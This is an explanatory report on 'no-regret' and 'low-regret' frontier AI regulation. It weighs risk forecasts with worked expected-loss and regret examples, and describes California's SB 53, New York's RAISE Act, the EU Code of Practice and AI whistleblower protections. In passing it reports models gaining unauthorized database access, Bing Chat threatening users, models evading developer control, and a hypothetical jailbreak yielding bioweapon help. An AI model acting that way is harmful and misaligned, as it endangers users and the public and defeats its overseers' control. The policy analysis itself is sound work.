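# No-regret and low-regret measures in frontier AI regulation

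## What "no-regret" and "low-regret" mean, and which laws are at issue

Frontier AI regulation governs companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union, California and New York have all passed such laws since 2024. The laws are meant to address severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Specialists disagree about whether these harms are likely, so legislators have looked for requirements that would be worth having even if the danger turns out to be small. Three common ones are protecting employees who report dangers (whistleblowers), requiring developers to tell the government about serious incidents, and requiring them to publish how they manage risk. Supporters call such measures "no-regret" or "low-regret", often interchangeably, although "no-regret"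 is a much stronger claim.

### How far apart the estimates are

The Forecasting Research Institute documented the disagreement in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over several months, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people trained in forecasting, with strong records on questions such as elections and wars) estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to change each other's minds. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

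Forecasts varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave figures too close to zero to read off a graph. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who doubt the catastrophic scenarios, analyzed these results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They calculated that the estimates of an expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower one differ by a factor of at least 100. Few participants changed their minds during months of debate, even though they were offered money for persuading others.

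The tournament predates ChatGPT, but a more recent survey found no more agreement. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on that survey, partly because the researchers who answered may differ from those who did not.

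Some of the evidence has since changed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that models have now found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. This bears directly on the risk of cyberattacks, but it is much less clear how much it should change estimates of the risk of extinction.

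Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could be long enough for a legislature to decide which forecasters to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and a second who gives the same forecasts except that she never goes below 1%. The second forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, but such events happen so rarely that her mistake barely affects her score. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way of grading probability forecasts, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first forecaster was better. Narayanan and Kapoor still lean towards the superforecasters, because trained forecasters have outperformed subject experts elsewhere. Their own argument gives that preference little support, since they also deny that skill on ordinary questions carries over to this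 one.

Legislators therefore have no agreed risk estimate to work from and must choose whether to wait for one. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because legislating too early may entrench rules that do not work, while legislating too late may leave people exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor reject most of what worried forecasters want governments to do. But they want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", a conclusion that worried forecasters could share.

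### Two different claims

In decision theory, regret is the difference between the result of the option someone chose and the result of the option that proved best. If a state passes a costly rule against a danger that turns out not to exist, its regret is what it would have saved by passing no rule.

A *no-regret measure* leaves society no worse off than it would be without the rule, even if the risk it addresses turns out to be negligible. A *low-regret measure* leaves society only slightly worse off if the risk turns out to be negligible, and helps substantially if the risk is serious.

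Let C be the full cost of a rule to society, S the side benefits it brings even if the risk is negligible, and B the further benefit it brings if the risk is serious. The rule is no-regret if S is at least as large as C. It is low-regret if S falls slightly short of C and B is large compared with the shortfall. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reporting rule costs $20 million a year and yields $5 million a year in side benefits, perhaps because companies find ordinary faults sooner. If the risk is negligible, the rule loses $15 million a year, so it is not no-regret. It may well be low-regret, though, if it would help prevent a disaster costing billions in the case where the risk is serious.

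The difference between no-regret and low-regret measures matters most to a sceptic. Someone certain that the risk is nil has no reason to object to a no-regret measure, because its other benefits cover its cost, but should reject even a very cheap low-regret measure, because it is worth its cost only if the risk is real. The case for a low-regret measure therefore depends on accepting that the danger might be real and deciding how large a loss counts as "little". An advocate who promises "no regret" but defends the rule by pointing to the catastrophe it might avert is no longer making a no-regret argument.

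The phrase "no regrets" became familiar through climate policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses it strictly, for ways of cutting emissions whose benefits, such as lower energy bills and cleaner local air, equal or exceed their cost to society, *not counting* the benefit of avoiding climate change. Insulating a draughty building can meet that standard because the saving on fuel may cover the cost of the work regardless of climate change. Laying wider storm drains when a city is already replacing its old ones is closer to low-regret. The city wastes a modest sum on larger pipes if rainfall doesn't increase, but avoids floods if it does.

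The IPCC's exclusion can also be used to test AI rules. A rule passes if its benefits cover its cost without counting any benefit that depends on averting an AI catastrophe.

Writers on AI policy have used the phrase more loosely. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor sort policies for making society more resilient to AI into four groups and call three of them "no regret". Those three include transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, adverse event reporting, whistleblower protections, research funding, AI literacy and support for a free press. They exclude the fourth group because its policies, such as encouraging open model releases, would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

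They justify the label by saying that the policies "will help regardless of the future of AI". This claim covers only benefits. A measure can do some good in every future and still cost more than it is worth in several of them, and the essay does not estimate what any of the three duties would cost. The earlier essay's phrase "on balance" is closer to the IPCC's standard. Whether whistleblower protection, incident reporting and publication each meet that standard depends on the details of the rules, so the report has to describe the laws first.

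### The three sets of rules

**California's SB 53.** The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) followed SB 1047, a stronger bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, submit to annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut them down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to implement the group's recommendations, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". It became law on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*).

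The act, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public archive of AI laws, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A developer whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. (How well such thresholds pick out dangerous models, and what the revenue line does for smaller companies, are questions for later sections.)

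All three candidate duties are in the act:

- Large developers must publish a safety framework, the document in which a company describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model.
- Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
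- No frontier developer may retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company.

The act's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, reach only the large developers.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on terms she had negotiated with lawmakers, and signed the amendment enacting those terms on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Under the state's official code, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it is not yet in force as of December 2026 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

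The amended text repeats California's definitions almost word for word, with the same computing and revenue thresholds, and applies them to models developed, deployed or operating in New York. It differs in three relevant ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, while California requires them only to describe their approach. The act also has no whistleblower section, so employees have only the protection that general law gives them.

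**The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice.** The AI Act is binding law. Developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the European AI Office (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *From Principles to Rules*). The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary to sign, sets out steps companies can take to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined and must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

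*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the research organization METR, puts the European threshold at 10^25 operations for a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of the American figure, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. Signatories of the Code report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm: 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 10 for a death. They also promise not to retaliate against workers who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities. The Code requires less publication than the American laws. Signatories give their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

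The EU AI Office has expected signatories to follow the Code since August 2025. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026, as was enforceable protection under the EU's Whistleblowing Directive for employees whose contracts fall under EU law.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers using more than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Same lines, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Models trained with at least 10^25 operations and deployed in the EU, unless waived |
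| Whistleblower protection | Yes, specifically for staff who work on risk | None in the act | Yes, through the Code and the Whistleblowing Directive |
| Incident reporting | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Publication | Framework (large developers); report with each new model (all) | Same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries, where necessary |
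| Effective | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

Both American laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. This definition matters to the no-regret claim because developers will file few incident reports if events of that kind never come close to happening. The reporting duty will then require little beyond watching for incidents, but it will also produce few side benefits to offset that effort. By contrast, a large developer must write, update and follow a published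 framework whether or not anything goes wrong.

Illinois and Connecticut have moved in the same direction. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, groups Illinois with California and New York and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, while Connecticut has adopted only whistleblower protections and internal channels for reporting risks.

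California may legislate beyond SB 53. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reporting and evaluations before release, but as of Tam's late-2026 survey none had become law and the federal safeguards remained voluntary.

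## The argument for acting when risk estimates may be wrong

The case for low-regret measures starts from the disagreement about AI risk and tries to reach a policy without settling it. In steps, it runs:

1. Nobody can show today whether the danger from frontier models is serious or negligible, and a legislature that waits for proof has chosen to have no rule in the meantime.
2. Some requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, cost society little if the danger is negligible.
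3. The same requirements reduce the harm substantially if the danger is serious.
4. Stricter rules, such as forbidding companies to release a model without a government licence, might reduce the harm further, but they cost society a great deal if the danger is negligible.
5. The cheap requirements produce information about the danger, and a legislature that adopts them can still pass stricter rules later.
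6. A legislature should therefore adopt the cheap requirements now and hold back the strict ones until it knows more.

The first five steps are factual claims, and any of them could be wrong. Steps 2 and 3 depend on how a legislature writes the rules, so nobody can judge them without seeing specific rules. A person can also accept one half of the conclusion without the other. For example, someone who thinks the danger is grave and close may want both the cheap requirements and a licensing law.

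Words such as "little" and "substantially" do not specify how likely the danger must be for the cheap requirements to be worth having. Putting numbers on the losses makes it possible to calculate that probability.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Real ones would be hard to find. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, discuss how difficult it is to assess AI regulation when its costs and benefits are very uncertain and the risk may be close to existential.

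Suppose a legislature can do nothing, pass a disclosure package (whistleblower protection, incident reporting and published safety frameworks), or require a licence for every frontier model. Suppose the danger is either negligible or serious. The table shows society's loss in each case, including the cost of the rule, on a scale where the loss from a serious danger with no rule is 100.

| | Loss if negligible | Loss if serious | Regret if negligible | Regret if serious | Largest regret |
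|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Disclosure package | 1 | 70 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Licensing | 30 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

An option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss in the same column. If the danger is negligible, having no rule is best, so the regret is 1 for the package and 30 for licensing. If the danger is serious, licensing is best, with a loss of 20, so the regret is 70 − 20 = 50 for the package and 80 for no rule.

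Let p be the probability that the danger is serious. An option's expected loss is the average of its two losses, weighted by how likely each is:

- No rule: 100p
- Disclosure package: 1(1 − p) + 70p = 1 + 69p
- Licensing: 30(1 − p) + 20p = 30 − 10p

The package has the lowest expected loss of the three options when p is between 1/31 (about 3.2%) and 29/79 (about 36.7%). No rule is best below that range, and licensing is best above it. When p is 10%, the expected losses are 10 for no rule, 7.9 for the package and 29 for licensing.

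In terms of the earlier quantities, a rule with cost C, side benefits S and further benefit B is better than no rule when p is greater than (C − S)/B. Here the net cost C − S is 1. B is 31 because the package lowers the serious loss from 100 to 70, and the 70 already includes the net cost. If the side benefits covered the whole cost, the break-even probability would fall to zero, and the package would be no-regret instead of low-regret.

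Legislators who accept the losses in the table therefore don't have to agree on a probability. One who thinks the chance of serious danger is 5% and another who thinks it is 30% should both vote for the package. But one who puts the chance at 1% should vote against it, because her expected loss is 1 with no rule and about 1.7 with the package. The median forecasts in the 2022 tournament, 0.38% and 3%, are both below the 3.2% threshold, although they were for human extinction, which is a narrower event than "serious danger" here. The package's cost matters most to people with low estimates, and it would have to be about a tenth as much to win over someone at 0.38%.

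### Minimax regret gives a different answer

Minimax regret is the rule of picking the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In this example it selects licensing, even though the package's advocates speak of "low regret". Licensing can turn out at most 30 units worse than the best choice, while the package can turn out up to 50 units worse.

People usually call a measure low-regret when they would lose little by adopting it needlessly. Minimax regret also includes what they would lose by doing too little.

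Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, wants policymakers to guard against that second kind of loss. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. When a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he recommends a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst losses in the table are 100, 70 and 30, so maximin also leads to licensing. Tokson called SB 1047, which Newsom later vetoed, a small step in the right direction.

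Neither decision rule uses probabilities. If the chance of serious danger were one in a million, both would still recommend licensing, with an expected loss of about 30, over no regulation, with an expected loss of 0.0001. Tokson avoids this result by limiting maximin to "nontrivial" risks, but someone then has to decide whether the risk is trivial, which is what the forecasters disagree about.

Tokson thinks the forecasts deserve more credit than Narayanan and Kapoor give them. An analyst can break an extinction scenario into parts: people develop AI more capable than themselves, they fail to align it with human goals, and it displaces them to the point of extinction. Each part has some precedent. For example, programs already beat people at chess, and invasive species have wiped out native animals. The analyst can then multiply the estimated probabilities of the parts, which makes the overall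 estimate easier to examine but not necessarily more accurate. If each of three guesses could be wrong by a factor of five, their product could be wrong by a factor of 125.

The case for licensing also depends on the loss of 20 in the table, which assumes that licensing works. Narayanan and Kapoor deny this in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect licensing to concentrate the market in a few companies, so that a flaw in one model would spread to every product built on it. If they are right and licensing leaves a loss of 75 when the danger is serious, the package would do better than licensing in both columns, and both minimax regret and maximin would favour it. People may therefore disagree about disclosure versus licensing because they expect licensing to have different effects, even if they agree about how to handle uncertainty.

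### What early information is worth

A legislature can start with disclosure and tighten the rules later if the evidence turns out badly (step 5 of the argument). The example so far has left this out by treating the legislature's choice as final. Keeping the later choice open has a value of its own, called option value.

Suppose that in half of the cases where the danger is serious, the package reveals it in time and the legislature switches to licensing. Society then loses 21, which is the 20 under licensing plus the 1 already spent on the package. In the other half it loses 70 as before, so the average loss is 45.5. Suppose also that the package never raises a false alarm, so the loss when the danger is negligible stays at 1.

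The package's expected loss is now 1 + 44.5p, so it beats no rule when p is above about 1.8% and beats licensing when p is below about 53.2%. Without the early warning, the range was 3.2% to 36.7%. The chance to learn therefore makes the package the best choice for many more people, including some with lower risk estimates and some with higher ones.

It can also change the choice under minimax regret. On the averaged figure of 45.5, the package's regret in the serious case falls from 50 to 25.5, which is less than licensing's 30. The package's regret is below licensing's whenever the warning comes in time in more than about 41% of cases. A more cautious legislature might treat a missed warning as a separate case instead of averaging it in. The package's largest regret would then still be 50, and licensing would remain the minimax regret choice.

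Assuming that there are no false alarms makes the package look better than it should. Suppose instead that, in a tenth of the cases where the danger is negligible, the disclosures alarm legislators into licensing anyway. The package's loss when the danger is negligible then rises from 1 to 4, and the package is the best choice only if the probability of danger is between about 6.8% and 50.5%. That lower limit is higher than it was with no early warning. A sceptic who expects legislators to overreact therefore has a sound reason to resist even a light reporting duty.

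The assumption that the danger would be caught in time in half of cases may also be too optimistic. After the veto of SB 1047 in September 2024, California took a year to pass SB 53 and three more months to bring it into force, and SB 53 is much less demanding than a licensing regime.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from Governor Newsom's working group, uses the early internet as an example of the harm caused by delay. The internet's early designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were already writing in the 1970s about how hard it was to secure computer systems. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and compromised between 5% and 10% of all connected computers within a day. Policymakers responded to individual incidents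 without reforming the underlying security, and the weaknesses remained as the internet became a commercial network.

Bommasani and Singer's group conclude from this example that governments should act while early choices are still open. The example supports that conclusion, but it gives less support to disclosure. Information has option value only if somebody is able and willing to use it, and policymakers did not act on the warnings the researchers had published.

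*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) bases its case on keeping options open. It calls for governments to hire technical experts, pay for model testing and set up secure channels for sharing information before any emergency, because each of these takes years. It argues that disclosure rules would waste most of the option value without a competent agency to read the disclosures.

### The same list from opposed premises

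Several groups of writers with very different expectations about AI have recommended much the same requirements. Each has offered its own test for which measures to adopt now.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades as electricity did, would not accept the expected-loss calculation above as a guide to policy. They distrust the probabilities. They also argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that it is uncertain whether a policy will help or harm, and that people disagree about how to weigh extinction or a loss of liberty. They ask policymakers to prefer measures that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. This is close to the "on balance helpful" test in their earlier essay in AI as Normal Technology.

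Their test compares the package with having no rule, separately for each column of the table, so it needs no probability. The package passes if the danger is serious but narrowly fails if the danger is negligible, because society is then 1 unit worse off. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this figure omits the package's effect on evidence. They want policymakers to count such effects alongside a policy's other benefits and risks, and they complain that very little is known about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. If information about such ordinary misuse is worth at least 1 unit, the package passes in both columns.

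They also prefer light measures because they hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson objects that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate many existing laws. But even a weaker version would favour disclosure over licensing, because a duty to publish a document restricts a company much less than a duty to obtain permission.

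In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three authors who had worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI radically transforms the world within a few years. The two groups disagree sharply about timing. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

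Both groups nevertheless supported actions they called "sensible in any possible future world". These actions would strengthen whistleblower protections and require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and have independent auditors evaluate models during and after training. The groups' reasons only partly overlap. *AI 2027* predicts that a company that automates its own research could set off a very rapid rise in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this would happen but agree it would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

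Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

- AI might bring about a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage their risks and benefits.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Governments will need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

Some proponents of low-regret measures oppose strict rules for now because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. The measures they support instead must "impose only negligible burdens on AI companies" and have a negligible effect on innovation.

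Winter and Bullock illustrate what they mean by negligible with a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. They say it would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department once every few months. Their description leaves out the work of running and writing up the safety tests that the email would describe. The companies did not object to the basic idea, which is some evidence that the burden would have been light, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the content and frequency of the reports.

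Winter and Bullock's test also leaves out the cost to taxpayers, which they expect to be large and are willing to accept. The benefits of a no-regret measure have to cover that cost too. They concede that most of their program would be redundant if AI progress stalled. They are defending low-regret measures to readers who already think transformative AI is possible.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to people who say that legislators should wait for better evidence before regulating AI. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule.

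Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. But they say that "the exact opposite applies to process regulation", because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures and call them all "risk-agnostic", meaning that the case for them doesn't depend on which risks turn out to be real. The list includes whistleblower protection, incident reporting and publishing redacted documents, as well as some more demanding duties, such as independent risk assessments.

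They also expect documentation to reduce harm directly, because a company has reason to take more care if the public or a court may later see its records. This gives some support to step 3 of the argument, but it is a prediction about incentives, and they do not measure the size of the effect. To the worry that information gathered this way could lead to stricter rules, they answer that legislators would then be acting on evidence. That answer is fair when the evidence is sound, but the calculation with false alarms shows how much is lost when the evidence is misleading.

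Bommasani and colleagues take a position somewhere between these. They say they are uncertain whether the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, but that if those people are right, failing to act now would be extremely harmful. They recommend steps towards transparency "even when causal links to potential outcomes or specific trajectories are not fully definitive". Their test mainly concerns the case where the danger is serious, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 test concerns the case where it is negligible. The argument for a measure is stronger if it passes both tests than if it passes only one.

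The agreement is good evidence that the case for these measures doesn't depend on one forecast. It is much weaker evidence that the measures are cheap, since people can agree on a test without checking whether a particular law meets it. The agreement is also less independent than it appears, because Narayanan and Kapoor wrote or co-wrote three of the works discussed here, and Narayanan reviewed a draft of the California report. All of these writers also see some role for new AI regulation, so the group doesn't include anyone who thinks existing law is enough.

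### What if the danger is serious?

In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology essay, a reader named Aryeh Englander accepted their 2024 test but asked whether policies should also be "on balance helpful even if the risk is high". He also doubted that, if forecasts of catastrophe are unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably make matters worse.

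The first point is easy to meet if "helpful" only means better than nothing. The disclosure package in the example lowers the loss from a serious danger from 100 to 70, so it helps in both cases if its side benefits cover its cost. But a loss of 70 is still very large, and a legislature that adopted the package and considered the problem solved would in that case be 50 units worse off than one that had chosen licensing. Advocates of low-regret measures can show that disclosure is a sensible first step without showing that it is enough.

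Englander's second point is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer. Their reasons for thinking that licensing would backfire, including the danger of relying on a few companies, are predictions about an unfamiliar technology, like the forecasts they reject. Their stronger argument is that people who propose restricting others' freedom should carry the burden of proof. This principle about legitimate government could justify holding back strict rules even if nobody knows whether the rules would work.

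### Why companies have not already done it

A sceptic may ask why companies have not already adopted all these measures if the measures cost so little and do so much good. Perhaps they cost more than they appear to.

One reply is that no-regret measures are defined by their effect on society as a whole, while each company considers its own costs. A landlord may refuse to insulate a draughty building because the tenant pays the heating bill. Economists call a decision's effects on outsiders externalities. A developer that reports a dangerous fault in its model bears the embarrassment and legal exposure itself, while much of the benefit goes to the public and to rivals, who can now avoid the same fault.

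Companies may also have reasons to withhold information or never record it. Casper and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant, which sometimes threatened users after its release in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published an account of the technical and management decisions behind them, although researchers could have learned from one.

Some legal advice warns companies that an engineer's email about a design fault could later help an opponent in court. Companies have lost cases partly because of such records, as Ford did in *Grimshaw v. Ford* in 1981. Without a duty to document dangers, a cautious company may therefore write down as little as possible. A company that kept careful records voluntarily would take on a legal risk that its less careful rivals avoided.

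In two older industries, useful information stayed hidden for a long time. According to Bommasani and colleagues, tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research while funding public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described climate projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives. The cases show that voluntary disclosure can fail badly when a company's findings threaten its sales, but not how often AI developers are in that position.

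The tobacco companies' silence led to a 1998 settlement that required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Being open earlier might have saved the companies money and been better for smokers, but executives judged on each year's sales had little reason to choose it.

A more modest version of the objection, that companies already do much of what the new laws require, is harder to dismiss. Winter and Bullock note that the American transparency laws mostly oblige developers to produce documents like those they were already publishing voluntarily. This makes the laws cheaper to comply with but also less useful. A fair assessment has to count only the costs and benefits that each law adds to what companies would have done without it.

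In the worked example, suppose that voluntary practice already accounts for nine-tenths of both the package's cost and its benefit. The law would then add a net cost of 0.1 and a benefit of 3.1, so the break-even probability would still be 3.2%. A law that adds little can therefore still be worth passing. It would mainly stop companies from dropping the practice or leaving out findings that reflect badly on them.

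### Harms that nobody foresees

Bronwyn Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for AEI, that much AI regulation wrongly assumes people can know in advance what might go wrong. Howell distinguishes managing risk, which works when people have that knowledge, from managing uncertainty. Generative AI systems are complex and changeable, and people use them in complex social settings, so nobody can list the possible outcomes beforehand. Rules built on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody has thought of. Since some harm is inevitable while society learns, Howell prefers rules for particular uses, together with ways of compensating victims, such as insurance.

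Howell's criticism applies most directly to safety frameworks. A developer can describe how it tests whether its models help with biological weapons because it already knows about that risk, but it can't plan for a danger it hasn't thought of. The criticism has much less force against incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which are meant partly to reveal unexpected problems. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Howell that analyzing risks in advance suits AI poorly, but they still recommend both measures.

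The argument for low-regret measures also does not require the rules to prevent every harm. In the example, the package only has to lower the loss from a serious danger by 30%. Compensation works only when the responsible company can afford to pay and the victims are alive to receive the money, so it suits a faulty product much better than a pandemic. Insurers would need records of past incidents to set their prices, so insurance and incident reporting would work better together than as alternatives.

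### Whether a 5% chance of success is enough

Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping options open. They argue that even a 5% chance that a policy has some positive effect on the most important invention in history would justify its cost a thousand times over.

Such a general claim does not follow from the arithmetic. A 5% chance of a benefit is worth paying for only if the benefit is more than 20 times the cost, and it is justified a thousand times over only if the benefit is 20,000 times the cost. For a $1 billion program, that means $20 billion to break even and $20 trillion to meet Winter and Bullock's description. "Some" positive effect could easily be much smaller than either figure. Winter and Bullock attribute a large share of AI's enormous overall importance to any program that might help.

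The argument also gives a government no way to choose between programs. The supporters of a testing institute, a hiring scheme and a new reporting system could each claim a 5% chance of improving the outcome, and the argument would justify funding all of them without limit. When the stakes are large enough, even a badly supported probability can justify almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor warned about this kind of reasoning in their essay AI as Normal Technology, comparing it to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however unlikely the reward.

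Winter and Bullock are more careful when others use large stakes to argue for restricting AI. They reply that the potential benefits may be as vast as the risks, and that restrictions in democracies might leave the research to authoritarian states. They also limit their own claim to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, and they treat any harm to innovation as a serious objection. With those limits, a more modest version of their argument holds up. If a reporting system costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of preventing $1 billion in damage, its expected benefit is $50 million, five times its cost. Anyone proposing such a system still has to justify both the 5% and the $1 billion.

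## Whistleblower protections

A whistleblower protection law forbids employers to fire, demote, threaten or otherwise punish workers who report a danger or a crime through approved channels. It requires very little of a company that already treats such workers fairly, since the company doesn't have to write a safety framework or send reports to the government. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, even some prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of an early version of SB 53, which proposed this kind of protection.

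Whistleblower protections place little burden on well-behaved companies, but that doesn't make them a no-regret measure. They can lead to weak lawsuits and leaks, and they help only if employees come forward and someone acts on their reports.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, the press reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a contract and giving up their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The contract would have barred them from ever criticizing OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million. OpenAI apologized after the press coverage and promised to drop the terms from future contracts.

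In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.

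Lawyers for some OpenAI employees also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, arguing that the agreements broke its rules. The employees were worried about AI safety, but their strongest legal argument concerned securities law.

### When dangerous conduct is legal

Suppose a safety tester finds that a new model gives extremely effective help with making a biological weapon after a little "jailbreaking" (wording requests to get around its refusals), and her employer decides to release it anyway. She could complain to her manager, write to the state Attorney General, contact a member of Congress or call a journalist. Whether the law protects her depends on what she reports and whom she tells.

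The Institute for Law & AI, which uses this example, considers Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important existing protection because most frontier developers are based in the state. It protects public and private employees who report a violation of any local, state or federal law to a government agency or internally. It doesn't cover the tester if releasing the model breaks no law. A court might still rule that firing her violated public policy, but she couldn't count on that when deciding whether to speak.

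The size of this gap depends on what other laws forbid. If the tester works for a large developer that has promised in its safety framework not to release such a model, SB 53 makes the release illegal, and Section 1102.5 should protect her if she reports it. Employees have less protection if their company has made fewer or weaker commitments.

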